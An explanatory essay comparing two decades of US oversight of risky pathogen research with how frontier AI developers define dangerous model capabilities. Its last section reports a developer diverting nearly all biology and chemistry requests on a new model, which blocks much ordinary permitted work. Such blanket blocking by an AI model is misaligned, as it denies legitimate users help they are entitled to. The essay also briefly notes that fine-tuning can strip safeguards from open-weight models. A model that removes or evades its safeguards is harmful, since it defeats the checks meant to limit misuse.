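# Deciding which frontier AI capabilities count as dual-use when users cannot be known: what biosecurity oversight teaches

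## Dual use, and why reviewers cannot judge the user

Technology or knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For more than twenty years, biologists, their funders and the US government have used this idea to decide which research on dangerous pathogens to restrict. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) and the governments that oversee them now face a similar decision. A model that helps a hospital find security flaws in its computer network can also help an intruder find them, and the developer must decide how widely to release the model before knowing who will use it.

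### Two meanings of one term

In export law, the term separates civilian from military uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations) defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, covers items that can serve both civil and military purposes, and expressly includes software and technology. A corrosion-resistant pump for a chemical works is a typical case. Export controls apply to transactions, which have a seller, an item, a destination and usually a named recipient whom an official can look up.

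Biologists use "dual use" more broadly than the distinction between civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after its committee's chair, describes a dilemma in which the same technologies can improve human life or serve bioterrorism. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it permits research for peaceful purposes and for defence. An army laboratory can therefore work legitimately on an anthrax vaccine, and the misuse can come from a civilian, such as a lone poisoner. Legitimacy depends on the purpose of the work, which an outsider can rarely infer from the work itself. The National Research Council pointed out that many methods for weakening a live virus to make a vaccine also have offensive applications,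 and its committee doubted that anyone could draw the line between legitimate and prohibited research in advance or check it from a distance.

The broader sense suits a general-purpose AI model better, because criminals and isolated individuals might misuse it as well as armies.

### From "dual use" to "of concern"

Nearly everything meets the broad definition, which is its obvious defect. Amy Patterson, then associate director for science policy at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), conceded at a meeting on university research policy that most life-science research could conceivably count as dual-use (Patterson, 2012, *Dual Use Research of Concern*). Most of it might yield something that somebody could eventually misuse, so the practical task was to find the small part with the highest potential for ready misuse.

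The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) uses several qualifiers to narrow dual-use research to dual-use research "of concern" (DURC). Reviewers must be able to reasonably anticipate the misuse from current understanding, which excludes remote speculation. Someone must be able to misapply the results "directly", which excludes findings that would need years of further work to become dangerous. The threat must be significant and its potential consequences broad, which excludes harms on the scale of an ordinary crime.

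AI needs the same narrowing, perhaps more urgently. Writing code, summarising papers and planning a project are dual-use in the loose sense, and a developer that withheld every such ability would have nothing to release. Much of the narrowing in AI relies on the idea of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available. A model that repeats a textbook account of how a toxin works has a dual-use ability but gives little uplift to anyone who has the textbook.

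The 2012 definition covers what the research could provide and how severe the harm from misapplying it could be, but not who might misapply it.

### The missing end user

Reviewers in biology know a good deal about the people who carry out the work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires applicants for federal money to name their key personnel and foreign collaborators. It also bars agencies from funding research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. But after publication, the knowledge is available to anyone who reads the paper, and there are too many readers to count. When the Fink committee surveyed the field, more than 10,000 life-science journals were in print worldwide, and the Medline database recorded 491,620 biomedical articles for 2001 alone. Techniques had spread so far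 that high-school students routinely did recombinant DNA experiments. The National Research Council thought it futile to imagine that governments could physically restrict access to dangerous pathogens and destructive biotechnologies, as they do with nuclear weapons and fissile material.

Asking users what they intend does not solve the problem either, because a stranger's brief explanation is weak evidence. Even a state can misrepresent its purpose for many years. The Soviet Union was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention, yet from 1972 until at least 1992 it ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, under civilian cover. By the early 1990s the whole Soviet effort employed more than 60,000 people.

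With AI, whether the users can be known depends on how the developer releases the model. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to users. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. If anyone can download them, the model is called open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that an open-weight model need not be open-source in the full sense, because developers often withhold the training data and much of the code. The weights are what matter for misuse. People can copy and share them indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them, so the eventual holders of an open-weight model are as unknown as the readers of a paper.

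A licence can forbid particular uses, but enforcing it is harder. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited military use.

A hosted model, by contrast, stays on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can see each account and request, and can run a safety classifier, a separate system that checks requests or answers and blocks or diverts those it rates as risky. This is an advantage over a journal editor, who never learns what a reader did next. But the developer has to judge purpose from text, and users can present their purpose however they choose. A vaccine designer and someone who intends harm could ask the same question about how a virus evades an antibody. Checking identity helps, but it reveals much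 less about what a person will do with the answer than about who they are and where they work.

### What is left to decide

A reviewer who cannot know the end user can still act on four things: the item itself, the people who receive it, the form in which it is released, and the conditions attached. Every measure the U.S. Government listed in 2012 for reducing the risks of DURC falls under one of these, and each has a counterpart in AI.

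| What a reviewer can change | In biology (2012 policy) | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| The item | Redesign the experiment; refuse or end its funding | Keep an ability out of the model; do not release the model |
| The pool | Classify the results; limit how far they circulate | Serve staff only, vetted customers, or the public |
| The form | Redact details; choose the content, time and venue of publication | Host the model, or publish its weights |
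| The conditions | Require biosafety and biosecurity measures and regular review | Set terms of use; run safety classifiers; monitor use |

These choices constrain one another, and the form of release constrains the others most. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model, and the conditions bind only people who choose to respect them. Users can strip out its safeguards at little cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident in the same way, and that standard tests often miss the change. A developer that hosts the model instead can later tighten the conditions or shut out a group of users. Publishing a paper in full is like releasing weights, because an editor who regrets it can do very little.

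When nobody can limit who uses a technology, the only thing left to act on is the technology itself. The United States reasoned somewhat like this when it gave up its biological weapons in 1969. According to the National Research Council, one reason was that the American programme was pioneering a technology that others could easily duplicate, and that the programme would probably inspire them to try.

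### A short map of US biology oversight

The National Research Council's Fink report of 2004 proposed that local biosafety committees, which already oversaw recombinant DNA work at some 400 US institutions, should also approve seven types of risky study it called "experiments of concern". *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) recounts how the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory panel, then helped to establish the label "dual-use research of concern" (DURC). A DURC policy for federal agencies followed in March 2012 and one for research institutions in 2014. By then, two 2011 studies on how H5N1 bird flu might spread through the air between mammals had shifted attention to gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The White House paused funding for some of this work in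 October 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), White House guidance of January 2017 opened the way to resuming it, and that December the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework, known as P3CO, for reviewing proposals to create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy combined DURC and P3CO oversight and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump set it aside that month with Executive Order 14292. Its replacement, approved on 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for a category called dangerous gain-of-function research and supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued eight days later, kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the new review body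 and NIH's own detailed requirements were in place.

### How the two fields differ

Biology has a physical stage that AI mostly lacks. Someone who reads how to alter a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and the law can regulate this stage. The Federal Select Agent Program, for instance, regulates who may possess, use and transfer certain pathogens and toxins. A copy of a model's weights is ready to use, and making another costs almost nothing, although running a large model takes expensive hardware. How much this difference matters depends on the harm. A person who misuses a model to plan a biological attack still needs a laboratory, just as the reader of a paper does, whereas a person who asks for an attack on a computer network may get the finished tool.

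The 2026 policy sets its boundary close to this physical stage. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design novel forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. It does cover a proposal to create the designed agent if the agent would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The design work, where an AI model can contribute most, therefore stays largely outside the newest biology rules, though the White House is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

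Biology and frontier AI also differ in who funds the work. The US government pays for much of the biological research it worries about and has governed it mainly by attaching conditions to grants, which leaves some research uncovered. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector, and its *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. The US government acknowledges in its 2026 policy that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at all US entities would take further legislation. In frontier AI, the same gap covers nearly the whole field, because private companies build the models with private capital and no public funder can set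 conditions. Özcan and colleagues described one result as of mid-2025. There was no commonly adopted standard for open release, so one company could publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release.

The last difference is that a model is much broader than a research proposal. A proposal names an organism and a planned change, so a reviewer can form a view of the likely result before the work begins. Under the 2026 policy, research has the potential for a listed outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. Experiments can still produce surprises, so the U.S. Government requires researchers to stop at once and report within 24 hours if their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research. A frontier model comes out of training with thousands of abilities, most of which nobody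 specified individually, and its developer has to find them by testing. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without systematic evaluation beforehand, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. A developer that holds back a model because of one dangerous ability also withholds everything else the model can do, whereas a funder that turns down an experiment loses one line of inquiry.

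## How biology decided which research to restrict: pathogens, experiments and consequences

Research funders need a rule for choosing the few grant proposals that deserve special review. Between 2004 and 2026, US advisers and officials wrote five such rules. They first sorted research by type of experiment, then by experiment and pathogen together, then by how dangerous the resulting pathogen would be. The newest rule is based on the consequences for society. AI developers face much the same choice when they decide which model abilities to treat as dangerous. They can list the dangers they already know, or describe the outcomes they fear and leave someone to judge each case.

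### Seven experiments of concern (2004)

The Fink committee started from experiments rather than organisms. Its seven "experiments of concern" were those that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change the range of species a pathogen infects
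- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted this work reviewed locally rather than banned. Because the categories name no organisms, they apply to an obscure microbe as readily as to anthrax. They also apply to weak microbes, so they cover a good deal of harmless work.

None of the committee's seven categories covers building a virus from scratch, although the committee knew of American researchers' 2002 announcement that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

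### A listed agent and a listed effect (2012)

The 2012 DURC policy narrowed the research subject to review by adding a list of organisms. A project came under review only if it involved one of 15 agents and toxins and researchers could reasonably expect it to produce one of seven effects. The list included familiar threats such as anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox, and also the H5N1 bird flu virus, as Akst reported in *Risky Research Review* when the policy came out. Reviewers then judged whether a project that met both conditions was "of concern".

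Most of the seven effects came from the Fink list. The drafters kept resistance, detection, transmissibility and host range, and replaced weaponisation with the broader effect of making an agent more stable or easier to disseminate. They added making a host population more susceptible and generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent. In 2007 the NSABB had proposed covering the reconstruction of any extinct agent, but the 2012 policy covered reconstruction only of agents already among the 15.

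An administrator with no training in virology can check a proposal against a list of 15 names in a minute, and a laboratory that works with none of them knows that the restrictions don't apply to it. But the list's drafters had to choose the names in advance, and they included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people less than a decade earlier.

### Horsepox: an extinct virus that nobody had listed

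In January 2018 the journal PLOS ONE published *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans. Evans's group at the University of Alberta had rebuilt the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Most virologists believe horsepox is extinct in nature, and it poses little known danger to people. The work raised concern about smallpox, a related virus that disappeared from nature in the late 1970s and survives officially in only two laboratories. If a small academic team could rebuild one poxvirus from purchased DNA, locking up the remaining smallpox stocks offered less protection than governments had supposed.

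The project fell outside US oversight for three reasons. Horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company with Lederman as its chief executive, funded the work in the hope of developing the virus as a safer smallpox vaccine. And the work took place in Canada.

In November 2016, Evans disclosed the result to the World Health Organization's advisory committee on smallpox research. The committee recorded that his laboratory had sought approval from the relevant regulators, but that the regulators might not have fully appreciated the significance of the synthesis. By the time PLOS ONE's dual-use committee reviewed the manuscript, the virus existed and the news had been public for months. That committee concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

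Evans argued that the poliovirus work had long since shown such synthesis was possible, so the world should plan for it. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, disputed the other half of the justification in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales for the De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2018). He argued that safer smallpox vaccines already existed and that the case for needing this one was weak. No public body had been required to assess the justification before the work started.

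### Pandemic potential instead of names (2017)

P3CO, the 2017 framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, defined the pathogens it covered by their properties instead of listing them. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people, and also likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death. It counted as "enhanced" if researchers produced it by increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, and a proposal to create one needed review.

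A reviewer could apply this test to a virus that nobody had seen before. The test was also much narrower than the DURC policy. It left out threats confined to animals and crops, pathogens that are deadly but spread poorly, and pathogens that spread well but cause mild illness. It also excluded unmodified natural pathogens, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and some vaccine work.

The word "enhanced" led to disputes because it requires a comparison. The Congressional Research Service describes an early one, over NIH-funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers had put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus and found that the resulting viruses could infect human cells. Some critics argued that the 2014 funding pause should have covered the project, and that P3CO review should have followed. Others answered that nothing had been enhanced, since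 the original virus could infect human cells too. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither policy's criteria.

### The Boston University coronavirus: enhanced compared with what?

The same question came up in public in October 2022, when a team at Boston University posted a preprint about a hybrid coronavirus. The team had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original 2020 strain to find out why Omicron caused milder disease. In a type of mouse unusually vulnerable to the virus, the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the animals infected with it, while the original strain killed all and Omicron killed none.

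The hybrid was far more dangerous than Omicron but slightly less dangerous than the original strain. Newspapers mostly reported the comparison with Omicron, while the university insisted on the comparison with the original strain.

The university and its funder also disagreed about whether the team should have cleared the experiment with the funder. Emily Erbelding, a division director at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded the team, told the health news site STAT that the researchers had not cleared the work with her institute. She said they had not made clear in the grant application or the progress reports that they planned this experiment. Boston University replied that it had no duty to clear the work with NIAID because the experiment was not gain-of-function research and the university had paid for it. The preprint acknowledged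 NIAID because federal grants had helped to develop the tools the team used. The university's own biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work.

NIH said it would examine whether the experiment had been subject to its grant rules or to P3CO. The outcome of that examination is much less well documented than the dispute that led to it. The examination did not stop *Nature* from publishing the peer-reviewed paper in January 2023.

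Two local bodies had reviewed the proposal, so the scientists had not evaded review. The failure was in the test for referring it to a higher level. Experts at a university and a federal institute could read the same framework and reach opposite conclusions, because it did not specify which strain to compare with or how closely federal funding had to be connected to the experiment.

### Two categories (2024)

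The 2024 policy, which never took effect, combined a longer list of agents with a broader test for pandemic pathogens. According to the Congressional Research Service, Category 1, the successor to DURC, covered every agent and toxin regulated by the Federal Select Agent Program, while the earlier policy had covered 15. Category 2, the successor to P3CO, covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". A pathogen now needed only to cause moderate to severe illness, and disrupting people's existing immunity counted as an enhancement, as did increasing transmissibility or virulence.

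A pathogen could also qualify "regardless of its progenitor agent", so reviewers were to judge mainly the finished organism's threat. That would have helped with the Boston hybrid. Its Omicron spike was known above all for evading existing immunity, and which parent strain was worse would have mattered less.

The policy was received fairly warmly. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long pressed for tighter control of this research, gave the policy an A minus and found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

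The people who would have had to apply the policy were less happy with it. Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers together for two days in Reno in October 2024. Participants did not know how to define "directly" or "reasonably", and they pointed out that "highly transmissible" might mean different things to an epidemiologist and a biosafety officer. One noted that people on campus alter the host range of low-risk organisms "all the time", and dreaded having to assess every strain of *E. coli*. Others asked whether the common cold, which spreads everywhere, counted as a pandemic, though nobody wanted the policy to cover it.

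Experienced staff at the workshop could read the text closely and still not know what it covered. The participants were invited, so the workshop cannot show how common such confusion was across the country.

### Seven outcomes and a societal test (2026)

The policy of July 2026 has no agent list. The U.S. Government calls this a shift to a "risk-based approach". Research with a biological agent is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

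1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response, or the effectiveness of a vaccine, against the agent
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or helping it to evade detection
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
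7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be such that it "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

A footnote places mirror organisms under the first outcome. These hypothetical microbes would be built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules and could, in theory, threaten all life on Earth. Scientists disagree about whether it is too early for such a ban, according to *Science*'s report on the policy, which the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

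The seven outcomes are close to the seven effects in the 2012 policy but omit some of the qualifiers. The 2012 policy exempted work that disrupted immunity if it had a clinical or agricultural justification, and it covered extinct agents only if they were on the list. The new definition of a biological agent is also very broad, including microbes that harm any living organism, spoil food or damage equipment. The seven outcomes therefore exclude little by themselves, and most of the narrowing depends on the societal test.

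The U.S. Government defines "significant negative societal consequences" as substantially negative effects on one or more critical areas, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. Smaller effects on several sectors can add up to a significant one, and an "information hazard" (harm that comes from knowledge spreading) can also count. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. Under a footnote, reviewers must weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, so two experiments with the same risk could be classified differently because one is more useful.

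DGOF research cannot receive federal money, but "potential DGOF" research can once a single federal review body has confirmed that it does not meet the definition of DGOF. The two categories share the same societal test but differ in how likely the listed outcome is. DGOF research is intended to produce the outcome, does produce it, or carries a substantial risk of it, while potential DGOF research "could potentially" result in it.

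The policy does not define "substantial risk", but it defines "has the potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts. The experts need not be confident that the outcome will happen, but it does not count if they consider it technically possible yet highly unlikely. The drafters took this wording almost unchanged from the 2024 policy, where it explained "reasonably anticipated".

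Suppose a panel of virologists estimates a one-in-ten chance that a modified virus will spread more easily, and agrees that the consequences could be serious. One in ten is surely non-trivial, so the project is at least potential DGOF. It is ineligible for funding if it is also a substantial risk, but there is no way to determine that from the text, and two competent panels could decide differently.

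Other passages make the boundary harder to find. Researchers must halt federally funded work that has not been through federal review if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", a test that applies "potential" twice. Applicants for potential DGOF funding must submit a risk mitigation plan, yet the U.S. Government specifies that such a plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF research to go ahead. The drafters probably meant that doubtful projects should be redesigned during review until they are clearly outside the ban, but applicants would have to infer this.

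### The horsepox study under each definition

We can test the horsepox study against all five rules if we ask separately whether each rule's definition covers the experiment and whether the rule binds the people doing it.

| Rule | Does the definition catch the study? | Whom does the rule bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | No. None of the seven experiments is the rebuilding of a lost virus | Nobody. It was a recommendation, aimed at US institutions with biosafety committees |
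| DURC policy, 2012 | No. Extinct agents counted only if listed, and horsepox was not | Federal funders and, from 2014, institutions receiving federal money |
| P3CO, 2017 | Almost certainly not. Horsepox was unlikely to spread uncontrollably or kill many people | Applicants for health department funding |
| 2024 policy | Probably not. Horsepox was not a select agent, and the clause on extinct agents reached only those with pandemic potential | Would have bound federally funded research and institutions |
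| 2026 policy | Probably yes, as the reconstitution of an extinct agent, if reviewers accept the information hazard as a serious consequence | Recipients of US federal life-science money; the ban itself covers only federal funding |

If NIH had paid for the identical experiment at an American university in 2016, the DURC policy would still not have required a review, because its definition did not describe the experiment. The 2026 definition probably does, but the funding ban would not apply if a private company paid for the experiment in Canada today. The better definition solved one of the two problems, but it did not extend the reach of the funding rules.

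Even the "probably yes" in the last row depends on judgement. Horsepox is unlikely to cause widespread severe illness, so a reviewer would have to decide that the serious consequence is what the work teaches others about smallpox. The developers would point to the vaccine and could cite the footnote on countermeasures in support.

The 2026 policy settles one of the two disputes over the Boston hybrid. An institution that receives federal life-science money must now report potential DGOF research each year, even if it paid for the work from other sources, so the university's use of its own funds would not have exempted it. The policy still sets no baseline for deciding whether an agent's harmful consequences have become worse.

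### Predictability against coverage

A list tells researchers in advance whether the rules cover their work. It also goes out of date, and people come to treat it as complete. One practitioner recorded by Gillum and colleagues wanted a list for guidance but feared that anything not on it would become "automatically okay". The 2012 list missed horsepox, even though the people who drew it up knew that someone might rebuild an extinct virus. They made that one of the seven effects, but limited it to viruses they had already thought of.

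A test based on outcomes avoids that error, but somebody has to predict the outcome. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said in the report carried by 虎嗅网 that researchers cannot always tell beforehand what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The Congressional Research Service adds that a broad definition can restrict research that raises no safety or security concern, while a narrow one may have little effect. It also notes that people can manipulate the wording of any definition to keep their work outside it.

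Some evidence suggests that the outcome test can be broad in practice. Reason (2025) reported that in July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments under an executive order whose wording the new policy largely follows. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Biologists do not usually consider tuberculosis a likely source of a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. So many tuberculosis experiments may have been suspended because resistance to treatment is one of the outcomes in the test, and drug resistance is a major subject of tuberculosis research. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, without using a pathogen directly. A rule based on a list of pandemic threats would not have restricted most of this work. The suspensions are not final, however, and reviewers may yet clear many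 of the projects.

An agency can combine a list with an outcome test, either by attaching examples to the test or by adding a clause to the list that covers unlisted agents. The 2024 policy tried a combination of this kind. Many outside experts were pleased with it, but it bewildered the staff who had to use it, which suggests that a combined rule can have both the vagueness of an outcome test and the paperwork of a list.

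### The quarrel over the 2026 wording

Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, was much less sure about its replacement. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries weight because he wants stricter controls. Gronvall went further, telling Reardon she thought the policy was intended to chill all kinds of infectious-disease research. The policy's wording supports her fear of a chill better than it supports her claim about intent.

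The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the distinction between dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and potential DGOF research "ambiguous as written" and objected to pairing broad definitions with a heavy penalty. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research may lose its federal funding and be shut out of new life-science grants for up to five years. Under such a rule, a cautious university will report too much or steer its staff towards safer subjects. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would rather see investment in facilities and training than risk prohibiting research on illness (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

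Pressure also came from people who wanted stricter rules. Some opponents of gain-of-function research were disappointed in 2025 that the executive order did not immediately ban funding for it, according to Reason.

In a statement published with the policy, the U.S. Government said it had replaced several "complex and subjective policies" with "a single, clear standard", and that it did not intend to impede basic or applied research. HHS, the health department, defended judging research by its potential consequences instead of by "a limited list of pathogens", and said work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics could continue. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that some categories of research are too risky to pursue.

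The 2026 text does set a single standard, since it replaces four others. The claim that it is less subjective is harder to accept, because the sorting depends on the words "substantial", "significant" and "non-trivial". The Reno participants had made nearly the same complaint about the 2024 policy. Under that policy, though, a wrong guess would mostly have meant an unnecessary or a missed review, whereas now it can make a project ineligible for federal money.

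Several Reno participants asked for real case studies, with an explanation of what had worried the government in each. One proposed borrowing the graded confidence levels that intelligence analysts use, so that "likely" would mean roughly the same thing at every university. The 2026 policy contains neither case studies nor graded confidence levels. It gave funding agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance on applying it, and the most useful thing they could include would be worked examples of a substantial risk and a merely potential one.

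## How developers and governments define a model capability of concern

US biology policy took two decades to move from naming organisms to judging consequences. AI developers and governments have had much less time and tried more kinds of definition. Some definitions sort whole models by how much computing was used to train them or by what they could help a person do. Others sort users' requests by subject or technical content. A developer can combine these approaches, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, did in 2026. It judged that a new model fell below its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, then blocked the public from using that model for nearly all of biology.

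### Size: the "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, brought the term "dual-use foundation model" into US policy. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. To meet the order's definition, a model needed "at least tens of billions of parameters" (roughly, weights). It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make or acquire weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because users can cheaply remove them from models with openly released weights.

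Nobody can tell whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks without testing it, so the order also set a provisional rule based on computing alone. Developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

A computing threshold is as easy to apply as the 2012 list of 15 agents. A developer knows before training begins whether a model will cross it, and an official can check the figure without understanding virology. But the 2012 list named organisms that biologists knew to be dangerous, whereas an operation count is only a proxy for danger. The count does not measure what the model learned, and a developer that finds a more efficient way to train can produce the same ability while staying under the limit. The nearest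 equivalent in biology is probably the select agent rules' exemption for very small quantities of toxin, which works because twice as much of a toxin can poison more people. The order's much lower threshold for biological models suggests that its drafters knew danger did not rise as predictably with computing power.

### Applying DURC to AI models

Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis made the most direct proposal for borrowing from biology, in *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models* (2024). They argued that governments and developers could redefine the DURC criteria for large language models. They acknowledged that DURC had drawbacks as well as advantages in biology, but valued it partly for its political role in making the public aware of what the technology could do.

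The words that narrow the DURC definition transfer fairly well to language models. A developer can ask whether someone could misuse an ability "directly", and whether the harm would be significant. The unit of review transfers badly, because a language model has no counterpart to the single planned experiment in a proposal.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), by Jaspreet Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues, avoids much of this difficulty by covering only models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences. It draws on biologists' experience with dual-use research to list the capabilities that matter most. It recommends that developers test for these before deployment and give priority to any that could enable pandemic-scale harm. DURC fits such models well because each performs only a few kinds of task. For example, predicting which mutations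 help a virus escape antibodies closely matches the effect on immunity that DURC covers.

General-purpose models have since begun to do this specialised work too, so a list that applies only to biological models no longer covers every model with the listed abilities.

### Capability thresholds

Most large developers define a capability of concern by what a model could help someone do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025 and that nine of these set capability thresholds. It also reproduces the biological thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives newer wording for Anthropic's biological thresholds.

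| Policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (2026) | CB-1: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, potentially catastrophic weapons. CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to novel ones | Risk categories in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework |
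| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the engineering of a threat without human intervention | High: removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help |
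| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) | Uplift level 1: helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift level 1: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at the same scale |

These thresholds resemble the 2017 P3CO framework more than the 2012 list, because they describe a property and leave someone to judge whether a given case has it. They also describe the person who might do harm, which the US biology definitions did not. The developer cannot know who its users are, but it can ask how much the model would help a science graduate or a well-funded team of experts. Most companies separate the risk of a novice making a known weapon from the risk of an expert making a new one.

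OpenAI's wording also settles what to compare the result with, a question that caused trouble over the Boston University coronavirus. OpenAI measures assistance against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Because this baseline is fixed, a company cannot excuse a dangerous model by arguing that last year's models were nearly as dangerous. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, which has much the same effect.

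"Significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" are as open to interpretation as "substantial" and "non-trivial" in the 2026 gain-of-function policy, so two companies could read the same test results differently. Microsoft's policy, which METR also quotes, puts a model in its second-highest category if the model gives an expert "meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a novel threat. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is harder to reach, because the model must be able to stand in for a rare specialist.

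Governments have mostly left companies to word their own definitions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The US government has its own category, the covered frontier model, but uses a classified benchmark to identify such models.

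### Subject areas: the biology boundary on Claude Fable 5

A threshold may show that a model needs stronger safeguards, but the developer must still decide which requests to block. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided this mainly by the subject of the request.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for vetted organisations. Safety classifiers checked requests to Fable, and when one detected biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. App users saw a notice of the switch, but software developers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. At launch, Fable diverted most biology and chemistry requests, whereas classifiers on earlier models had blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons.

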